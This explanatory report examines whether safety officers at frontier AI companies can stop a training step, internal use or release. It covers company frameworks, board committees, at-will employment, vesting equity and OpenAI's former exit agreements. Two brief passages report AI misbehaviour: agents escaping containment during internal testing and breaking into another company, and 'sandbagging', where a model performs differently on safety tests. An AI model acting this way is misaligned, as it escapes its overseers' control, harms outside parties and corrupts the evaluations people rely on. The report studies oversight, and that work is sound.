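# Can AI safety staff say no? Employment terms, equity and the power to stop a release

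## What does it take for a safety officer to be able to say no?

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. These safety staff range from researchers who run tests to the head of safety. A safety officer is a named member of that staff whose judgement the company's own rules require before a release or a training step. Her position is awkward because the company that needs her honest verdict also pays her, often partly in its own shares, and can usually dismiss her. If a model is to be held back, a particular person inside the company has to do it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold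 it back".

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on a Thursday. On Monday, the head of safety, who is also the safety officer, learns from late tests that the model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and write working attacks on them without human help. She thinks a fix would take six weeks. The company has announced the date, large customers have signed contracts, and the executive in charge of the launch also sets her bonus. No law forbids the release. Whether it goes ahead on Thursday depends partly on the company's rules and partly on her terms of employment.

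### Training, internal use and release

Outsiders see the decision to release the model publicly, but by Monday the company has already made two others that the safety officer might have refused. It has chosen to keep training the model, which tends to make it more capable, and it has let employees use the model for practical work, perhaps with access to internal code and computers.

AI companies now describe these as separate steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, in which models run in sandboxes (closed computing environments), followed by internal and then external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves on. Amodei wants legislators to require a risk assessment when a new frontier model starts training, when internal use begins and at general release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a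 Japanese report on his essay.

The separation matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped containment during the company's internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. A right to refuse public releases would not by itself have prevented that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, discusses the risks of developing and testing models internally.

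Each decision can also have its own test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" cyber ability needs safeguards against malicious users before external deployment, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. At the "Critical" level, the written rule was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company can also permit some internal uses and not others. Mynavi News describes an Anthropic trial in which, for 14 days after training ends, staff may use a new top model for safety and security research but not for making its successor more capable.

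If the head of safety can refuse only the release, the company may keep running the model on its engineers' machines for the whole six weeks. It may also keep training the model, so that the version she approves is no longer the one her team tested.

### Advising, escalating, withholding a signature, halting

The weakest power a safety officer can have is the power to advise. She can recommend delaying a launch, but the chief executive can weigh her advice against signed contracts and launch anyway without breaking any rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies credit for designating people who can advise and challenge management on risk. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received half marks for this on the assumption that its governance board plays that role.

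Escalation means taking the dispute past the chief executive to the board of directors or one of its committees. Three days is a short time to assemble part-time directors, who may know only what executives have told them about the model. The company can release the model before the board decides unless the rules require the launch to wait.

If a release requires the safety officer's signature, the model doesn't ship when everyone stays silent, as it would if she only had a right to advise. The signature amounts to a veto if only a defined higher body, such as the board, can overturn her refusal. Any override is then a decision by identifiable people, and somebody may later have to explain it. If the chief executive can quickly reassign the signature to a more willing colleague, the safety officer in effect has only a right to advise.

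Signatures work only at checkpoints, but trouble may start between them, halfway through a training run or a week after release, so the safety officer also needs the power to halt work at once. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build AI with human-level general ability, would let any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme danger trigger an initial halt. A pause instruction would have to go through only one named contact, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. This grading makes sense because an hour's stop disrupts little, so a junior researcher can have the right to call one, whereas a two-month stop is a decision about the whole project.

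There is a fair case against giving one safety officer the stronger powers. She may be wrong. She would share the blame for an accident but lose little from a needless delay, so she may refuse too often, and a six-week delay could send customers to a less careful rival. Letting another body override her meets part of this objection, provided that body is not simply the team that wants to launch. But the board could still overrule an officer who is right.

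### The right to decide and control over the decision

The power someone holds on paper may differ a good deal from what they can actually do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. A car owner has the right to choose which repairs to pay for, but the mechanic who has inspected the car often makes the choice in practice. In Aghion and Tirole's corporate example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

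An adviser can therefore hold real authority without a veto. If the chief executive understands little about cyberattacks and has always followed the head of safety's memos, the head of safety has in effect been making the decisions. But Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior defers to a better-informed subordinate only when their aims do not clash too badly. The two may want much the same thing for a small feature, but their aims may conflict three days before a large launch, and the head of safety may then lose her influence when she most needs it.

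The opposite case is a safety officer who has a veto on paper but no control in practice. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they became involved only once it was finished. An officer who first sees two hundred pages of test results on Wednesday evening is in much the same position, even if the release requires her signature.

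### Information, binding force and affordability

A safety officer's refusal is credible when the people planning a launch expect her to refuse if the tests go badly, and expect the refusal to hold. She must have the information to know that something is wrong, someone must be obliged to comply with her refusal, and she must be able to bear the consequences. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. When all three hold, she may seldom need to refuse, because the product team has good reason to bring her its problems early rather than just before launch.

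A safety officer needs accurate information as well as power and job security. Suppose that the company cannot launch without her signature and that a strong contract protects her job and pay, but her team tested a version of the model from three weeks earlier, before a dangerous ability appeared in the last stretch of training. She signs in good faith, and her power and security do not help. Colleagues may have kept results from her or scheduled the tests too late. The model may also be the source of the error. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model responds to safety tests differently from how it performs in real conditions.

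Her refusal has no binding force if the rules only let her advise, even if she knows everything on Monday and has no fear for her job. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the group cannot "filibuster". A binding refusal can also be too narrow. If her signature is required only for "general release", the company could give the model to twenty large customers as a preview without breaking its rules.

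Of the things that can keep a safety officer from saying no, being unable to afford it is the hardest to see from outside. An officer might have the test results and the power to block a launch, but would probably lose her job and most of her shares if she refused. If she then decides that the evidence is inconclusive and signs, the file contains her approval, with no dissent or override. A board member or regulator who reads it later may be unable to tell it from an honest approval.

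The conditions also depend on each other. A veto normally belongs to the post rather than the person. A head of safety's refusal won't stop a release if the chief executive can dismiss her and appoint a successor who approves it the next day, even if she has enough savings not to mind losing her job.

### The employment terms behind a refusal

How much money an employee risks by refusing depends largely on vesting, the schedule by which shares that a company has granted become the employee's own. If a grant of 4,800 shares vests in equal monthly parts over four years, an employee who leaves after eighteen months keeps 1,800 shares and normally loses the other 3,000. Many schedules have a "cliff", so that someone who leaves within the first year keeps nothing. Unvested shares gain value as the share price rises, so dissent becomes most expensive at the companies that are growing fastest. Some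 people accept this loss willingly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

Employment in the United States is usually at will, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, and the employer generally need not give a reason. A contract can replace this rule, for example by allowing dismissal only for listed causes such as serious misconduct. Without such a term, the company can dismiss the head of safety the day after her memo, and her shares normally stop vesting when she leaves. She can also resign, but she would then lose both her income and her authority to sign off on a release.

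A reporting line is the chain of people who set an employee's tasks, pay, promotion and dismissal. In the example, it runs through the executive in charge of the launch, who can penalise her refusal at the next bonus round without mentioning it. Reporting to the chief executive instead would remove that conflict, though he also wants the launch. Reporting to a board committee would give her more independence, but only if the committee actually sets her pay and decides whether she is dismissed. An executive may still control her budget and salary even if the organisation chart shows her reporting to the directors twice a year.

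Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer imposes because an employee raised a concern. It can be subtle, such as a smaller share grant, the loss of a team's computing time or exclusion from launch meetings. The employer's motive is hard to establish because it can usually offer another reason, which may be true. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts.

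Other industries have long had control functions, units such as risk, compliance and internal audit that check on the colleagues who bring in the money. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, draws on the auditing profession's standard scheme, the Three Lines Model, in which internal audit is the third line and gives the board assurance about how the company manages its risks. He warns that senior management can capture the auditors. AI safety teams fit the scheme only loosely. Some members test finished models, as a control function would, but others help train the same models to behave well, and a researcher who does both is partly evaluating her own work.

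### Objection as assigned work

The familiar whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing even though doing so isn't part of the job, such as an accountant who comes across false invoices or a nurse who notices fraudulent billing. Many whistleblower laws are written with such people in mind and protect reports of unlawful conduct, though some cover more than that.

The head of safety's memo differs on both counts, because the company hired her to write it and she may not be alleging any breach of the law. She judges that the model is too dangerous to sell this week, and a competent colleague might disagree. She may write a dozen such memos a year, most of them settled by ordinary argument. If the company later dismisses her, it will be hard to show that a particular memo, or any memo, was the cause. The company can also say in good faith that it has lost confidence in the judgement it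 hired her for.

A safety officer's normal duties may also bring her close to the conduct for which employers most readily dismiss people, because safety staff handle secret test results and sometimes discuss them with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He added that "talking to METR was my job". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had to do with raising safety concerns and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter had covered.

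## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies?

Most of the rules on who decides on a release are policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own. The main exception is at OpenAI, which has promised two state attorneys general that it will keep the powers of a committee of its directors. A head of safety's power to stop a release would therefore depend a good deal on which company employed her.

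### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is still the fullest public account of how the company decides on releases. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI plans to rewrite it, that much of the text dates from 2023, and that the company's models are now approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the 2025 version in September 2026, when it classed Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber ability. The posts from 7 October to 9 November in OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom include no replacement. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

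OpenAI's own researchers first test a model in the risk areas that the framework tracks, including biology and cybersecurity. They send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as an internal, cross-functional group of its leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. If it has, the researchers submit a second report, this one on the safeguards, and the group advises whether they reduce the risk enough for release. The chief executive or his delegate can then accept a risk that the group considers too high. Either can also decide before the group has finished its work, so the group cannot hold up a release by delaying.

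At OpenAI, the head of safety could take her hospital results to the group on Monday, and every member might agree with her. She could also argue that OpenAI has not yet "sufficiently minimized" the risk, as the framework requires at the High level. But the chief executive judges whether the company has done enough. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided it acknowledges the change publicly. An executive who wanted to launch on Thursday could argue that a rival had already done so.

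OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. A chief executive who finds a member obstructive can therefore replace her when her term ends, without dismissing her from the company. She would keep her salary and shares but lose her part in the decision. The framework has no rule on who sets the members' pay or who may dismiss them from the company. Presumably their ordinary managers do both.

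The group seems to have an even weaker role in decisions made before a model's public release. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the safety determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. If "may" means the review is optional, some models could move from research to internal use without the group seeing them.

It is also unclear how independent the testers are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework does not specify where the testers sit in the company or whom they report to, so OpenAI could move them under a product executive without amending it.

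There is some evidence that safety leaders at OpenAI have more authority in practice than the framework gives them. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters in August 2026 that researchers had to bring their training runs up to the new requirements before continuing. However long this took, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The new monitoring also uses computing power, with an overhead that Constantin puts at about 20%. But Glaese was describing a policy that the whole leadership had adopted after a public embarrassment. Her remarks don't show whether she could keep a training run on hold if the chief executive wanted it to continue.

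In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. A tool like this could speed up a halt, but someone must still have the authority to order one.

### The committee that can overrule OpenAI's management

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of outside directors, ranks above the chief executive. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would receive briefings on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. At that point only a decision by OpenAI's board gave the committee this power, and the board could have withdrawn it.

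It became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop the change, but both agreed, with conditions, not to oppose it. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware set out its own in a statement of no objection.

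Under these conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation rather than to the company that sells the models. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can order precautions, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings and see the same information. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

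This means the head of safety would no longer have to prove that the model had crossed a line in the framework. If she persuaded the committee on Tuesday that the hospital flaws were too dangerous, it could stop the launch for that reason alone. The chief executive could not lawfully use the company's sales forecasts to justify overriding its order, and OpenAI could not remove the committee's power by publishing a new framework.

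However, an employee with a warning would first have to reach the committee. The attorneys general's conditions protect the committee's authority to act on a warning, but they do not give staff the right to put a case before it or protect the job of an employee who does. They also do not require the committee to approve each release, so a model goes out if the committee does nothing. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who then chaired the committee, described its power modestly, telling the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request that OpenAI delay a model until the company had taken certain precautions.

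### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has a safety officer in the full sense. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models. He also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. The contract reviews could matter in the example, because an officer who reads customers' contracts in advance can object to a fixed launch date while the company can still change it cheaply.

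Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of the company's models and of whether their benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the result and "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Ordinarily they decide first, and then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

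The phrase "the CEO and RSO" could mean that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. That is the natural reading, and it fits the officer's separate duty to approve deployments. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It doesn't bar the chief executive from going ahead alone, and it doesn't require the dispute to go to the board or the launch to wait. Because the veto depends on how one reads the word "and", it is weak protection three days before a launch, particularly as the officer who interprets the policy is also a party to the dispute.

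Risk Reports also come out only every three to six months, so many releases fall between them. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, and its engineers may already be using the model during that time. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the AI commentator thezvi, also complains that a second document, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, has no binding rules on internal deployment.

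Anthropic has reduced the number of fixed rules that the officer could invoke. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It has kept narrower promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Another applies if all its competitors with such models can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet equal.

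The company remains free to pause in other cases, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in version 3.1. An officer who objects to the hospital model can still say that its risks outweigh its benefits, but he can no longer point to a broken promise. An executive can dispute a judgement about risks and benefits more easily than a breach of a written rule. However, a fixed rule can be badly out of date by the time it applies, and an officer with wide discretion can refuse a release that no one thought to prohibit.

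Anthropic requires wider approval for a decision to proceed if an argument about what it calls marginal risk "plays a major role". The argument is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar dangers. In such cases, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision that rests partly on such an argument. The difference matters because almost any launch decision takes some account of competitors, and whoever writes the report can strongly influence whether the competitors' role looks major or minor.

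### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation, investigate promptly, update the board on reports every quarter and tell it promptly about any substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its detailed reporting rules, adding a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

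These routes work best for procedural failures. Suppose Anthropic launched the hospital model without the officer's approval. Any employee who knew could report it, and so could the officer himself, which gives his approval some force even without an express veto. But if the officer and the chief executive both approved the launch and the head of the testing team thought they were wrong, she would have no breach to report. The promise against retaliation covers reports of potential non-compliance but does not clearly cover ordinary professional disagreement. The outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, since the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures and don't judge the quality of its decisions.

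The policy does keep staff better informed. At least 200 employees must receive each final Risk Report without redactions, and the rest of the regular staff get a lightly redacted version. An executive would find it hard to misdescribe the hospital tests when 200 colleagues can check the report against what they know.

### Who stands behind the officer, and who can remove him

The policy does not specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, who sets his pay, how long he serves or who can dismiss him. Without a special rule, the chief executive could presumably give the title and its power to sign off to a colleague more willing to approve a release.

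The choice of officer has so far partly made up for this. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders. A chief executive would find it much harder to push out a co-founder than a hired head of safety, and a co-founder can easily afford to lose a salary. But Kaplan also owns a large stake in the company whose releases he must judge, which an outside auditor could not. Any security he has is also personal, so an ordinary employee who later took the post on an ordinary contract would have the same duties but far less protection.

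An officer in conflict with the chief executive would need the board's support. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, made public in October 2026, describes who controls its board. The trust elects a majority of the directors through a special class of shares, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The members of the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

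The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove its own directors, who could then act as a board majority. Replacing directors who will not restrain a chief executive takes time, and the head of safety has only until Thursday. The trust's direct powers under the safety policy are weaker. It receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their criticism but cannot delay a release.

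Observers disagree about how secure the trust itself is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders and employees can together overrule it, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. He also regards the trust as a good body for corporate governance rather than for AI safety in particular. If he is right about the votes, a trust that backed the Responsible Scaling Officer against united founders could eventually lose.

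Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public make the matter more pressing. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

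### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigns release decisions to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and Google reviews it before an external launch. The framework's third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in September 2025, extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are highly capable at AI research. Google updated the framework in April 2026.

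A governance body within the company then decides whether the safety case is adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google gave three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google itself. Google DeepMind has said that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, one of the three people who announced the 2025 framework, jointly chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. The council's members therefore include senior managers with broad duties as well as safety specialists.

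Under DeepMind's framework, a general release should not go ahead until the relevant body has accepted the safety case. On paper this is stronger than the advisory role of OpenAI's group, because the launch has to wait for approval. But the approval belongs to the council as a whole, and the framework has no rule on whether one dissenting member can block it, who may overrule the council, or who appoints and removes its members. A head of safety there could argue against the safety case and be outvoted. DeepMind is also part of a much larger company, so the executives of Google and its parent, Alphabet, could presumably overrule a council that they had set up.

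### Meta and xAI

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce, and to withhold a model from release if the risk was high. Under the framework, researchers inside and outside the company contribute evidence on the level of risk, and "senior-level decision-makers" review it. The framework does not identify these people or give any safety officer a separate right of approval. Meta revised its approach in 2026 alongside its Muse Spark model, so the 2025 text is evidence of how the company has assigned such decisions but may not describe its current rules.

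xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It proposed "risk owners", people with responsibility for reducing particular dangers such as cyberattacks or a loss of control over the model. A risk owner knows which problem is hers, and her colleagues know whom to ask about it. The framework does not make a release depend on her consent, however, or describe how she could challenge a decision to launch.

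Neither of these 2025 frameworks has a published rule on who appoints, pays or dismisses the people who give safety advice. Appealing to the board would also be less useful than at other companies, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and Musk controls SpaceX. At either company, the chief executive could remove a director who sided with the head of safety against him.

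### Approval without security

None of these published rules gives an employee below the chief executive an express veto over a release, and none protects a safety officer from removal for refusing to approve one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, because the company requires his approval as well as the chief executive's. Google DeepMind's councils can collectively withhold approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most clearly binding power to halt a release, but its members are directors rather than employees.

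The table shows each company's published position. Where a company has published no rule on dismissal, the adviser's managers can usually dismiss her.

| Company | Adviser | Decider | Override | Who can dismiss the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | Leadership appoints the group for one-year terms; no published rule on dismissal from the company |
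| Anthropic | Internal specialists, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, through its general powers; the trust elects a majority of directors | No published rule for the specialists or the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance council | No published rule; presumably Google's executives | No published rule |
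| Meta (2025 framework) | Internal and external researchers | Unnamed senior decision-makers | No published rule; Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote | No published rule |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Risk owners | No published rule; presumably senior management | No published rule; Musk controls the parent company | No published rule |

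## What can a safety employee lose by objecting?

Suppose the head of safety refuses to approve the hospital model and the company dismisses her. Her salary stops, and she normally loses all her unvested shares. She may have to wait months or years to sell the shares she keeps. If she is working on a visa, she may also have to leave the country. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the shares are usually the largest loss by far.

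### Salary, severance and visas

Salary is probably the easiest of these to replace. Many jobs at OpenAI start at more than $200,000 a year, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Rival companies compete hard for people who have worked on frontier models. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned in May 2024 and publicly accused the company of putting products before safety. Anthropic hired him the same month. A less well-known researcher might take longer to find a job, especially after being fired.

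US employers generally owe no severance pay to someone they dismiss. Those that offer it usually ask for a promise not to sue in return, and sometimes for a non-disparagement agreement. The head of safety might therefore have to choose between several months' pay and her freedom to contest the dismissal or criticise the launch.

A safety employee who lost her job for objecting would need a reference to get another. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a hiring manager at one can easily ask a friend at another about her. Her former employer may also give its own account in public. OpenAI did this in a post on X about the three safety researchers it had dismissed, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute that account, but any employer that would have to trust them with unreleased models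 will know what OpenAI said.

Foreign staff may also lose their right to stay in the US. A worker on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled professionals, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave. If her employer was also sponsoring her for permanent residence, she may have to restart that process with a new employer. Savings don't remove these risks, so objecting can be much riskier for one employee than for a colleague with the same title and shares.

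### Notice periods and non-competes at Google DeepMind

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. California voids almost all such clauses, which protects most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Press reports in April 2025 described non-competes of six months for some of DeepMind's British staff and up to a year for senior researchers. Some stayed on the payroll during this time without working. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said employees were writing to him in despair about how to get out of these terms. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and it used non-competes selectively.

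Paid notice partly benefits an objector. A head of safety who resigned from DeepMind over a launch might receive her salary for months, while a colleague in San Francisco could lose hers the same day. But during notice she is still an employee and owes the company loyalty and confidentiality, so she would have little freedom to criticise the launch while the public was still discussing it. A year is also a long time to be away from a field where models change every few months. She might be able to spend that year at a non-profit evaluator or a government institute, depending on how broadly her contract defined a competitor.

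### Equity at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fore cites. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public. The average includes executives and star researchers, so a typical safety researcher may have received much less. It also covers only one year, so someone with several years of grants could have far more than $1.5 million still to vest.

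Many Anthropic staff hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The company's filing for its stock market listing shows that these options carried paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The remaining $46 billion still depended on people staying in their jobs.

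Anthropic had also promised staff 1.03 billion shares as restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee has worked there long enough. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports that the holders would not yet have met this condition on 19 November, when trading began. At the issue price of $83, the units would be worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

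Few people would lose exactly $16 million, but the filing does not show how the company divided the awards. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites estimates from Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 5,100 employees hold equity worth more than $1 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra counted only vested equity, at a slightly lower share price, and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million. Both firms relied on models, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. If both are roughly right, many newer employees will be millionaires only if they stay.

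What a safety employee can lose depends more on when she joined than on her rank. Options that Anthropic granted up to the end of 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents each. An employee with 100,000 of those options had a gain of more than $8 million at the issue price. If they have all vested and she has sold some of the shares, she may be able to object freely. A colleague who joined last summer to do the same safety tests may have no vested equity.

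Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. His account is some evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, though he runs a business that trades in such shares. People may also stay because they like the work or trust the company. His account doesn't show that anyone has kept quiet about a safety problem, since a safety researcher could stay for the money and still object.

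### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity, which employees tend to assume is already theirs. For many, it was probably worth millions of dollars. The company asked them to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. They could lose the equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms. The terms became public through two articles on the news site Vox, the second of them by Piper (2024), *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

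OpenAI then paid its staff in units of a holding company. A termination letter required leavers to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The holding company's founding documents repeated this condition. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who took part in tender offers, the occasional organised sales in which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash.

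The dismissal clause would have been the most dangerous for a safety officer. A researcher who resigned could keep her units by signing the papers, but an officer the company fired for refusing a launch might have lost all their units even after signing everything.

Departing staff had little time to consider the papers, and most gave in and signed. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within the seven days. It warned another that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third declined to sign and took legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he might be unable to sell them.

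Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 after two years as a governance researcher, refused to sign. This put about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME. He thought it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired, so refusing preserved only part of his freedom to speak. He later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which called on AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns.

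Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have, The Hindu reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his colleagues had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, according to leaked papers cited by Business Insider. Kwon had signed a termination letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a non-disclosure agreement that offered an employee only equity that had already vested in return.

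The signatures show that the executives approved these terms, but they don't prove that each man had read every clause, since executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. Still, somebody at OpenAI was using the clauses to press people to sign. Whatever Altman knew, an employee deciding whether to sign had good reason to take the threat seriously, and the threat could work even if OpenAI never cancelled any units.

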